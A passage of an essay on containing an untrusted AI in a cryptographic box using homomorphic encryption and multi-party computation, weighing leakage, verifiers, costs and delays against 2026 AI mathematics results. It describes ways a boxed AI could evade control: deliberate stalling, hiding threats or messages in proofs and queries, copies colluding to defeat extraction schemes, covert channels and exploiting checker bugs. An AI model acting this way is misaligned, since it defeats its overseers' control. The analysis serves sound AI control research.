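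The theory is much less help with an AI that stalls on purpose. It compares a schedule with the best possible one for the same program, and an AI that chooses when to answer also determines how good that best schedule is. Restarted copies can't adapt to earlier runs because they don't remember them, but every copy could still withhold its answer until token 100,000, making shorter runs useless. Or each copy could answer only if its random numbers match a one-in-a-million pattern, in which case even the best schedule needs about a million runs. From outside, stalling like this looks the same as an honest AI working on a very hard problem. Operators can use restart schedules to plan for a slow AI, but they also need a limit on total spending in case the AI is stalling.

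### Why a web search is harder to box than a year of thinking

The AI produces only ciphertexts, however long it thinks. But someone has to read a web search query to answer it, so the key holder must decrypt text that no verifier has approved. A simple program can check a proof, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a search query is harmless.

The operators also have to hide when the AI sends requests and how long they are. They might have the machine send one request after every 1,000 tokens, each exactly 1,000 bytes long, and send an encrypted blank if the AI has nothing to request. If the AI needs a fact just after a request has gone out, it has to wait for the next one, and the tokens it generates in the meantime may be wasted. Replies need a fixed length too, because the circuit has to reserve room for them.

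Fixing the times and lengths stops the AI from signalling through either, but the contents still get out. With 50 requests of 1,000 bytes, the AI can send

50 × 1,000 × 8 = 400,000 bits,

compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer and 4.4 for a schedule of 20 checkpoints. That is room for about 8,000 words of English or a working computer program. The replies make matters worse, since the AI can learn what its earlier requests achieved and adjust the next ones.

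Limiting requests to an approved list of documents greatly reduces the leak. If each request can only name one of 1,024 documents, it carries 10 bits, and 50 requests carry 500.

Experiments and human feedback raise the same problem in a more serious form, because someone has to carry out the AI's instructions or read what it wrote. Christiano imagines a brilliant genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a companion to his post on cryptographic boxes. He says the owner can't hope to gain anything by interacting with the genie in the ordinary way. A person commenting on a boxed AI's drafts is in much the same position as the owner.

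Messages into the box are safer than messages out of it. Anyone can encrypt a message under the public key, so people can send the AI advice without leaking anything if they write it without seeing the AI's work.

### Supplying the data in advance

Operators can avoid most requests by giving the AI a library at the start. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when its AI agents worked on a famous problem about fluids. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*.

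How much time this adds depends on where the operators put the library. Suppose it contains 54 research papers, the number that Claude, Anthropic's AI, downloaded during a mathematical project described below. Assuming 30,000 tokens per paper, the library is 1.6 million tokens long. If the operators put all of it in the prompt, prefill would take about two weeks on one H100 at the speed that You and colleagues reached, and longer when we include attention over such a long text. The AI would also have to take the whole library into account for every token it generated afterwards. ROSETTA's time per token rises by 1.6 minutes between contexts of 512 and 8,000 tokens. If it kept rising at that rate, the library would add nearly six hours to each token.

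Keeping the library outside the context and letting the AI look things up takes far less computation. The machine can fetch a page the way AR-HE fetches the embedding of a chosen token, by multiplying an encrypted list by the whole library. Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the library contains about 6.6 billion numbers, slightly fewer than the model has weights. One look-up therefore takes about as many multiplications by readable numbers as generating one token, and the library needs about as much memory as the weights. Adding a 1,000-token page to the context takes about another 12 minutes. The machine has to fetch and add pages at fixed times, whether or not the AI needs one, but nothing leaves the box.

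The computation per look-up grows in proportion to the size of the library, so a library of a trillion tokens of web text would take about 600,000 times as much. A cached copy of the internet is therefore not feasible, and the operators have to guess which documents the AI will need.

The box is meant to keep the AI from running unencrypted, including while it reads. This rules out processing the documents without encryption and encrypting only what comes after, a shortcut that would otherwise be possible when the documents are public and the weights are readable.

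### Which research tasks fit

A task is closed if the operators can supply everything the AI needs at the start and state in advance what counts as an answer. The table sorts some common kinds of research by these two criteria.

| Task | Contact needed during the run | What a verifier can check | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search | None | Whether the proof establishes the stated theorem | Good |
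| Program synthesis against fixed tests | None | Whether the program passes | Good if the programs run briefly |
| Data analysis | None if the data are complete | Predictions about data held back from the AI | Good for a fixed question, poor for exploration |
| Laboratory science | Every experiment | Usually nothing until someone does the experiment | Poor, except in a few planned rounds |
| AI research | None in principle | The score of a trained model | Poor, except for theory and very small experiments |

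Program synthesis takes extra padding because the encrypted machine has to finish every test, while a developer stops testing a program at its first failure. If there are 100 tests and a typical bad program fails the second, the box does 50 times as much testing. Each test also needs its own step limit, since a program might loop forever. A program that passes may still do something harmful on other inputs, which matters if the operators plan to run it outside the box.

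In data analysis, predicting which patients will respond to treatment is a good boxed task because a verifier can score the predictions against held-back data. Nobody can write a check beforehand for a request like "find something interesting in these records", so it doesn't make a good boxed task.

Laboratory work is easier to manage if the AI plans in rounds. Suppose it chooses 96 compounds in each round, enough to fill a standard plate, from an approved list of 10,000. The number of possible choices limits the leak to about 780 bits per round, or 3,900 over five rounds. That is a hundredth of the leak from the 50 free-text requests, although the operators still have to be sure that every compound on the list is safe to test, alone or with the others.

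Training a model inside the box multiplies the computation by h, which makes it hard to treat AI research as closed even though its experiments are themselves computations. Training processes many tokens at once, much like prefill, for which h was about 45,000 in You and colleagues' work when compared with batched requests. With that overhead, an experiment that takes one GPU-hour unencrypted would take about five years. Running the experiment outside the box would be quick, but the AI's own code would then be running on an unencrypted GPU.

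### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics gives the best evidence that some open problems are closed tasks once they are stated precisely. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that this is very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so nobody had to steer the model while it worked on those.

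One exception was a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the places where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. OpenAI's model proved that they stay within a certain distance of that line. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists this among the results that didn't follow the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. But its formal statement is only nine lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the operators of a box could have written it before the search began.

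The budget also depends on the success rate. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A verifier that accepted only the full statement would have passed about 234 answers out of 4,000, so if every run had the same budget, the operators would pay for about 17 runs per accepted answer.

A strict verifier can waste a good run, as a result Anthropic published in August 2026 shows. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. If Claude had been in a box whose verifier accepted only a proof of the hypothesis,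 the verifier would have output 0, and the operators would have destroyed the new theorem along with the AI. They could have set the verifier to also accept any proof of a share above 41.6%, but only if they had thought of that beforehand.

Most of that project would otherwise have suited a box. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going", which operators could encrypt in advance and feed in at fixed points. Claude downloaded the 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the discovery, and people could do that check after decrypting the answer. The 2,400 shell commands and hundreds of Python scripts would be harder to box because, although they need no outside contact, they would have to run under encryption with fixed step limits.

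The September project on fluids was larger and involved more human decisions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 100 agents first spent 50 hours on a simpler set of equations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. After they succeeded, OpenAI moved most of its resources to the main problem, as Interia's *Koniec 90-letniej zagadki?* reports. Up to 10,000 agents then worked on it at once, and they produced the proof 88 hours after the project began.

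Operators of a boxed AI could make the same decision by splitting the work into two runs, the first ending with a verified answer to the simpler problem. In the second run, the agents' 2.7 million messages to each other would stay encrypted and so leak nothing. But the agents could no longer choose whom to message or when, because the circuit would need a fixed schedule of messages, many of them blank.

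The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November needed much more guidance. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain approaches. The problem is closed, since *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) sets out the exact Lean statements and reports computer checks of the whole proof. But Alpöge had to read Claude's ideas to decide where to direct it next, and a box would have prevented that. Claude might have found a proof without him, though we can't tell from this project how long that would have taken.

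Even the unguided runs are very long for encrypted computation. At ROSETTA's 5.18 minutes per token, measured on a model far smaller than these, an agent would take 10 to 200 years to generate 1 to 20 million tokens in sequence. Claude's August project used 31 million output tokens, which would take 60 encrypted copies about five years if they shared the work equally. The fluids proof used about 130 billion, which would take 10,000 encrypted agents 128 years at 13 million tokens each. If encrypted generation sped up to one token a minute, a million tokens would still take almost two years. For now, the best candidates for a box are problems that a model can solve in thousands of tokens, or that many copies can work on in parallel with short runs.

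## Comparing the value of an answer with the cost of a boxed run

A boxed run makes sense if the answer is worth more than the encrypted computation costs and arrives soon enough to be useful. The second condition is usually harder to meet. A run that takes ten hours and costs $100 without encryption would cost $100 million in a box with h = 100,000 and p = 10. Some answers are worth that much, but the run would also take about 1,140 years on the same hardware.

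### What may leave the box

The value of an answer depends partly on how much of it the operators are willing to decrypt. A longer answer can be more useful, but it gives the AI more freedom in what it writes, and so more influence over its readers. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (December 2010), Christiano gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also contains an encoded threat, which tricks its readers into giving the AI more power.

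The number of different answers that would pass the verifier is a better measure of this influence than length alone. The two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, smaller one first, make a long and possibly valuable answer, but only one answer is correct, so the AI controls just one bit.

| Output | Bits the AI controls, at most | What the operators get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verifier's verdict only | 1 | Knowledge that a stated theorem has a proof |
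| An answer that is unique | 1 | The answer itself |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 10 | A recommendation they can test |
| A 10-kilobyte formal proof | 80,000 | The method of proof as well |
| A 300-page textbook | About 5 million | Anything the AI chooses to explain |

A verdict alone can be worth a lot. If the verifier is sound and passes an encrypted proof, the theorem is true, even though nobody has seen the proof. That is enough for an engineer who needs to know that a chip never gives a wrong result. Mathematicians would learn much less from it, since they mostly want to know why a theorem is true. A "no" is worth little to anyone, because the AI may have failed to find a proof or refused to give one.

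Lists of permitted answers are useful when no program can check the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study "oracles", AIs that can only answer questions. They assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible output would lead to the AI's release, so they let the AI choose only from a list of answers that people already consider safe. For example, it could say which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. To judge its advice, the funder pays for the recommended project and another chosen at random, then compares the results.

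Safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Even if every 5-bit message is harmless, two AIs could each give half of a harmful 10-bit answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each AI to care only about the reward for its next answer. The operators of a cryptographic box can't count on that, because they don't know what the AI wants, which is why they are boxing it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers. A few answers, chosen at random, go unread, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI gets no reward for the answers people read, and it is already off when they read them. It therefore does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. If one run in 20 goes unread, this adds only about 5% to the cost of each answer that people read. But an AI that learned this way inside a box would need a full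 encrypted run for every lesson, because it gets feedback only on unread answers. The questions also have to be ones that events will settle, such as a company's future profit.

Free text has the widest range of uses, and no known verifier can make it safe. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a reader suggested having the AI write a textbook, with exercises, on how to build a friendly AI. Christiano replied that letting a person read an unconstrained textbook from such an AI was "clearly absurd".

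### Getting a proof out one bit at a time

Christiano's companion post describes a way to get a whole proof out of the box without letting the AI choose which proof. The operators ask one copy of the AI for a proof of length 1, a new copy for a proof of length 2, and so on, and see only whether each copy succeeded. Once they know the shortest length, they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then 00 or 01, and so on until they have the whole of the alphabetically first proof.

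This takes about two questions per bit. In a cryptographic box each question is a separate encrypted run, so a 10-kilobyte proof could take 160,000 runs. Christiano also outlines a faster version, which needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits:

1. The operators find the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range. Since 2^40 is about a trillion, this takes 40 questions.
2. They add random constraints, for example that a randomly chosen set of the proof's digits has an even sum. Each constraint rules out about half the remaining proofs. If a thousand proofs have the shortest length, about ten constraints leave only one.
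3. They find the right number of constraints by halving again, which takes up to another 40 questions.
4. They ask a last copy for the one remaining proof and decrypt all of it.

For the 10-kilobyte proof, this comes to about 34 questions and a final run, so the operators pay for 35 runs instead of one.

A copy can find a proof and say it found nothing. Christiano assumed that each copy would care more about its own reward than about later events. His readers pointed out that the copies might cooperate without communicating. Each could predict that the others will reject every proof except one that carries a useful message, and do the same. The operators would then get the kind of proof they were trying to avoid. Christiano accepted the objection and added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". An operator who doesn't know the AI's goals would be paying 35 times as much for protection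 that may not exist. It is more sensible to pay for one run and then decide whether to decrypt the proof or only the verdict.

### The verifier needs a budget too

The verifier also runs under encryption, so it needs its own step budget and a limit on answer length. If a valid proof exceeds either limit, the verifier rejects it and the operators have paid for a run that gives them no answer. With a staged budget, the verifier has to run again at every checkpoint.

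Some answers are very easy to check this way. To check two 1,024-bit factors, the verifier multiplies them, which takes about a million one-bit multiplications by the schoolbook method. The steps are the same whatever the factors are, so the check needs no padding.

Formal proofs are harder to check under encryption. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks a proof by comparing each step with a few logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This makes it possible to trust a proof too long for anyone to read. But a kernel is an ordinary program, full of the branches and memory look-ups that encryption handles worst.

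The next table gives times for nano-lean, the fastest checker on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The unencrypted times come from Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, which counts each checker's instructions and converts them to time at 6 billion instructions per second. The encrypted times use Christiano's 2010 guess that one processor instruction would take about 300 homomorphic operations and that, even with dedicated hardware, a program would run a couple of billion times slower.

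| Proof | File size | Unencrypted check | Encrypted check, 2 billion times slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small test proof | 8.7 KB | 0.6 milliseconds | 13 days |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler | 1.5 GB | 16 seconds | 1,000 years |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 63 seconds | 4,000 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, first release | 61.5 GB | About 11 minutes (scaled by file size) | 42,000 years |

These times for encrypted runs exclude the memory scan at every instruction. The scanning can run in parallel, so it increases the cost more than the running time. It might be affordable for the small proof, but not for files of a gigabyte or more.

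A checker designed for encryption would do better. Suppose a proof is a plain list of steps, each of which follows from two earlier ones. The checker finds those two by scanning every earlier step, so a proof of n steps needs about n² comparisons, or a million for 1,000 steps and a trillion for a million steps. The operators can also check any public library beforehand without encryption, so the encrypted run has to check only the AI's own steps.

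The problem is worse for long answers, such as the first Riemann proof. It had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the size of the exported proof as over 61.5 billion bytes. Head Topics reports that a checker called nanoda, running without encryption, accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. But a boxed AI would first have to write it. At an assumed 15 tokens per line and ROSETTA's 5.18 minutes per token, that would take one AI about 2,600 years, not counting the time needed to find the proof.

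Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take about 11 years to write at the same speed. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is between these two in length. It has about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. AI-written proofs can apparently be far longer than necessary, so a strict length limit could save a lot of time, although the AI would have to use some of its budget to shorten its work.

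Random tests can also make checking easier. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 post, proposes using boxed AIs on mathematical problems through interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks random questions that the AI can answer reliably only if its claim is true. A simpler example is checking the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Recomputing it takes a billion multiplications. Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s takes only three million, and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Twenty such tests take 60 million multiplications and miss a wrong product less than once in a million. The operators have to add the random numbers after the AI has finished writing, or it could prepare for them.

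For a proof as long as that of the Riemann Hypothesis, the only practical option at present is to decrypt it onto an isolated computer that checks it and reports one bit. The Lean and Mathlib communities did something similar with the real proof. To guard against anything malicious in the source files, they checked an export that contains no runnable code, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. This costs almost nothing, but the AI's unchecked output is then unencrypted on a real machine, where it could exploit a bug in the checker.

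One of the experimental checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena has such bugs and accepts five of the arena's 97 invalid proofs. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This protects well against a false theorem, but it doesn't rule out a strange file harming the computer in some other way.

Before the run, people also have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. For the Yang–Mills proof, five physicists did this afterwards, and the check took about two weeks. In a box, a mistake in the statement could waste the entire run.

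### The break-even condition

Let V be the value of the answer, q the chance that the run produces an accepted answer, c the average plaintext cost and K the cost of checking. The run is worth its cost if

q × V > h × p × c + K.

The answer also has to arrive in time. If the plaintext run takes t hours, extra hardware makes the boxed run s times as fast, and the answer stays useful for D hours, then

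h × p × t / s < D,

with a little less time available if the check is slow.

V is the value that the boxed run adds. If a safer AI is likely to find the same answer a year later, V is only the value of having it a year earlier. V can also be much smaller than the problem's fame suggests. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but told Mint that it would probably not change how physicists work.

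### A $100 run in a box

Here is the cost of the ten-hour, $100 run for three values of h and two of p, assuming the check costs little and the boxed run uses the same number of machines.

| h | p | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | $20,000 | 83 days |
| 100 | 10 | $100,000 | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 | 2 | $2 million | 23 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | $10 million | 114 years |
| 100,000 | 2 | $20 million | 228 years |
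| 100,000 | 10 | $100 million | 1,140 years |

If the answer is worth $1 million, the operators break even at h = 5,000 when p is 2, and at h = 1,000 when p is 10. Both values of h are much lower than the working value of 40,000 for one user with readable weights, but they seem possible with better software and chips.

The waiting time is a bigger obstacle. At h = 5,000 and p = 2, the run would take over 11 years. In the earlier example, an answer had a 30% chance each year of becoming useless. Its expected value would fall to about two-thirds of the original after 1.1 years and to about 0.03% after 23 years.

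Today's costs may also be higher than the table shows. If the $100 is an AI company's price for a run on shared GPUs, the batched value of h applies, which is about 6 million. With p = 2, the boxed run would then cost $1.2 billion. The wait would still depend on the one-user value of h and would be about 91 years.

### How far more hardware can shorten the wait

Adding GPUs to a single encrypted run helps a little. If eight GPUs sped up text generation as much as they sped up prefill in You et al., the 1,140-year run would take about 305 years and cost $214 million.

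Splitting the task works much better, when it is possible. Suppose the ten hours consist of 10,000 independent attempts of 3.6 seconds each. Ten thousand machines could make all the attempts at once and finish in about six weeks, still for $100 million. But even at its best unencrypted speed, an A100 can generate only about 450 tokens in 3.6 seconds, and these would have to include all of the AI's reasoning for that attempt.

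Most tasks have some steps that can't run in parallel. If 1% of the ten hours must run in sequence, the boxed run will take at least 11 years, however many machines the operators buy.

Waiting for faster encrypted computation may produce the answer sooner than starting now. If encrypted computation doubled in speed every year, the quickest way to finish the 1,140-year run would be to wait 9.6 years and then start. The run would then take about 1.4 years, so the answer would arrive after about 11 years. Starting immediately makes more sense if the operators can move the encrypted state to faster machines during the run.

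### Putting a published result through the same sum

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one of the few AI research results with a published cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on several problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI spent $15 million, which matches Willison's figure for all the problems together.

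Finding the proof took 88 hours, and OpenAI needed another 17 to write and check it in Lean. A boxed AI would have to do both, because the verifier can only check the formal version. The plaintext run is therefore 105 hours long.

With h = 100,000 and p = 10, the boxed run would cost $6.5 trillion and take 12,000 years. With h = 10,000 and p = 2, it would cost $130 billion and take 240 years. Even with h = 100 and p = 2, it would cost $1.3 billion and take 2.4 years. More agents wouldn't shorten the wait much, because the original run already had about 10,000 working at once. If a boxed proof were worth $1 billion to someone and p were 2, the run would cost less than the proof was worth only if h were below 77. The official prize for the problem is $1 million, less than the estimated cost of the unencrypted run.

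The smaller results that OpenAI released in October are much closer to affordable. They took an estimated 1 to 20 million tokens each, which would cost $50 to $1,000 at the same public price, so the $100 run represents them reasonably well. A full solution takes about 17 runs, so solving one problem in the box would cost $340,000 with h = 100 and p = 2. With h = 10,000, it would cost $34 million, far too much for an ordinary mathematics paper.

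### How long developers can wait

Recent decisions by AI companies give some idea of how much delay they will accept for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a developer were willing to wait that long for a ten-hour run, h × p could be as high as 100 without any parallel speedup, which allows an h of 50 when p = 2.

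A developer's lead over its rivals also limits how long a boxed run can usefully take. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. After three months, anyone might therefore be able to run a similarly capable AI without a box. With p = 2, a run that takes ten hours unboxed would finish within that time if h were below about 110. A company that boxes an unreleased model may have longer, since its lead over the public is larger.

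At ROSETTA's current speed, six weeks allows a budget of about 11,700 tokens, and three months allows about 25,400. With p = 2, the average task could therefore need about 5,800 or 12,700 tokens, respectively. These figures are for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

A boxed run doesn't have to hold up a company's other work, so the six-week comparison applies mainly when the developer needs the answer, such as a proof that a security system has no flaws, before going ahead. If the answer is only useful to whoever gets it first, the time available may be even shorter. Willison recounts that Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked for almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI heard a rumor about their work, started its own project on September 1, and had its proof four days later.

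## Looking for a cheaper box

At ROSETTA's speed, a boxed AI needs 36 days to write 10,000 tokens, nearly all of it spent on arithmetic on ciphertexts. Christiano told a reader in 2010 that FHE was a much bigger hammer than the problem needed. He said large speedups should be possible in theory, because cryptographers had never had a reason to work on unfriendly AI.

Terrisse's Game of Life scheme from July 2026 replaces FHE with secure multi-party computation (MPC), which splits a computation among several machines so that no one of them learns the data. Two groups of cryptographers worked out how to do this in the 1980s. *FHE can't save us* discusses adding MPC to FHE, which would increase the overhead, rather than replacing FHE with it. Terrisse had earlier hoped to build a box from a quantum encryption scheme, but he found a way to extract information about the program from it.

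### A line through a hidden point

Suppose the operators want to hide the number 4. They work only with the whole numbers 0 to 10, and whenever a result falls outside that range, they add or subtract 11 until it fits. They pick a random slope, say 3, and take the line 4 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Machine 1 receives the height at x = 1, which is 7. Machine 2 receives the height at x = 2, which is 10. The height at x = 3 is 13, so machine 3 receives 13 − 11 = 2. The numbers 7, 10 and 2 are called shares of the secret.

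Machine 1's number, 7, reveals nothing about the secret. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 7, or 1 with a slope of 6, and each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely, every secret remains as likely as before, however much computing power the machine has. FHE can't offer this guarantee, because it relies on problems that someone might learn to solve. Any two machines together can find the secret, since two points determine a line. Machines 1 and 2, for example, can compute it as 2 × 7 − 10 = 4.

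For a second secret, 2, the operators picked a slope of 5. Below are the shares of both secrets, 4 and 2, followed by what the machines can compute from them.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First secret | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Second secret | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Product, before messages | 5 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Product, after messages | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

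To add the secrets, each machine adds its two shares. Adding two lines gives another line, whose height at x = 0 is the sum of the secrets, so the machines don't need to communicate. They can also multiply a secret by a number they all know, because tripling every share triples the secret.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each machine multiplies its own shares, the results lie on a parabola. Its height at x = 0 is the correct product, but it takes all three machines to determine the parabola, and after one more multiplication the curve would need four points. To get back to a line, the machines jointly create a random number before the run, here 9, that none of them knows. They share it twice, once along a parabola and once along a line. They add the parabola's shares to their products and reveal the total, 8 + 9 = 17, which wraps around to 6. This doesn't reveal the 8, because no machine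 knows the 9. Each machine then subtracts its share of the 9 along the line (0, 2 and 4) from 6, which leaves the machines with shares of 8 on a straight line.

The machines can prepare the random numbers at any time, so each multiplication adds only one exchange of messages during the run. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can use the same exchange, so the delay grows with the number of layers of multiplications in the circuit, regardless of how many each layer contains.

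### Three times slower on one computer

Terrisse wrote a version of this protocol for bits, with XOR as addition and AND as multiplication, and used it to run cellular automata. For Breeder 1, a large pattern in the Game of Life, each update of the grid took about a second, three times as long as without the protocol. Rule 110, a simpler automaton that can also carry out any computation, ran at about 4,000 updates per second on a row of 256 cells. Rule 60, which uses only XOR and so needs no messages, reached 133,000.

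An overhead of three is far smaller than 40,000, but it includes only the extra arithmetic. All three parties ran on one computer, with their shares in separate lists, so the figure leaves out the time that messages would take between separate machines.

The machines in a real box need to be far apart. Each machine handles only random numbers, so no single machine's behavior can depend on which program is running. But a signal that combined the emissions of two machines could. Terrisse reports covert channels (unintended ways for a computer to leak information) that work over 87.5 meters, and recommends placing the machines at least a kilometer apart.

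Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so that distance would hardly slow his Game of Life. If the computers were on opposite sides of the Earth, each layer of multiplications would take at least 0.04 seconds.

### Language models under MPC

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published match to Terrisse's design. Three machines each hold shares of both the prompt and the weights, so no single machine can read the AI itself. On processors without GPUs, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds to produce its first token from an eight-token prompt and another 164 seconds to produce its second. A server of that kind can read roughly 200 gigabytes of memory per second, so generating a token without encryption would take at least 0.07 seconds. Counting all three machines, h is about 7,000.

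GPU systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on two machines with one GPU each. A third party, the dealer, prepares random keys for both machines in advance. Without this help, two-party MPC can't compute an AND gate unless it relies on a hard problem. The machines know the weights, as in most of the FHE systems.

A prompt of 16 tokens took 6.2 seconds, 32 tokens took 7.7 and 64 took 10.6. Each token adds 0.092 seconds to a fixed 4.7 seconds, so a one-token prompt should take about 4.8 seconds.

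That figure doesn't include a realistic network. Ma and colleagues add one with the formula

time = computation + 2 × data sent / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time,

where a round is one exchange of messages. They apply it to BERT-Base, with 0.89 gigabytes of data, and get 3.36 seconds on a local network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabyte per second and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds. Computation accounts for 1.02 seconds and data for 1.78, leaving 0.56 for the rounds. There must be about 1,100 of them, or 93 for each of BERT's 12 layers. Their projection for the larger BERT also implies 93 per layer.

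At the same rate, Llama's 32 layers need about 3,000 rounds per token. Scaling up from a smaller model suggests around 80 megabytes of messages. The GPU used here can read Llama's weights in 8.9 milliseconds, which sets the plaintext speed for one user.

| Distance between machines | Round trip | Seconds per token | Times slower than plaintext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kilometer of fiber | 0.01 ms | 5.0 | 560 |
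| Local network | 0.5 ms | 6.5 | 730 |
| Wide-area network | 4 ms | 17 | 1,900 |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 85 ms | 260 | 29,000 |

These estimates assume that the system can keep a cache and generate tokens one at a time, which Ma and colleagues did not test. On a local network, counting both GPUs and the 3.6 seconds of key generation, h is about 1,900, roughly a twentieth of the working value for FHE. The 328,000-token budget from the earlier example would take 25 days instead of 3.2 years.

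The keys are an obstacle to this schedule. The machines can use each key only once, and by the same extrapolation a single token needs about 59 gigabytes of them. If half goes to each machine over a link of 1 gigabyte per second, delivery takes 30 seconds per token and the run takes almost four months. But most of those 59 gigabytes are a fixed amount per pass through the model, however many tokens the pass processes. Sixty-four tokens processed together need 160 gigabytes, or 2.5 each, so an operator who ran 64 attempts side by side might need far less key material for each.

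MPC saves less time on long prompts. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) cut the time for a 512-token prompt on Llama2-7B from 429 seconds to 194, using two A100s, a dealer and weights that only one party knows. At 0.38 seconds per token, this is only about twice as fast as the best FHE prefill on one GPU, though that FHE system leaves the weights readable. The parties also exchanged 261 gigabytes, which would take 11 minutes to send at 400 megabytes per second.

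Some systems use FHE for matrix products and MPC for functions such as exponentials. According to *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026), MPC between a client and a server needs too many messages for large matrix products, while FHE is slow at everything else. The paper's hybrid generates tokens 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as older hybrids that have no encrypted cache. In a box, though, the key holder would be the client, and their computer would have to stay connected for the whole run.

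### Padding without a key holder

MPC doesn't reduce the padding factor p. Its machines can't read the finished flag either, so they need the same step budget as an FHE machine. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid system that reads documents of 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one GPU. Its sequence lengths, loop limits and order of operations are public and fixed in advance.

Smaller operations need padding too. Ma and colleagues give each one a fixed shape so that its size reveals nothing about the random masks. In one test, this raised the time for a single operation from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds. This padding adds to h, and their timings already include it.

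Stopping early is easier here than with FHE because nobody has to bring a secret key near the running AI. At a checkpoint, the machines send each other their shares of the finished flag and reconstruct that one bit. They already exchange messages thousands of times per token, so one more exchange adds almost no overhead. If a machine sent a false share, the others would detect it because the three points would no longer lie on a line. The doubling method would still bring p down to 1.2 in the earlier example and reveal the same 3.3 bits.

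Programs that use a lot of memory also benefit, because MPC machines can use oblivious RAM without a key holder by revealing the scrambled addresses to one another.

### Keeping the shares apart

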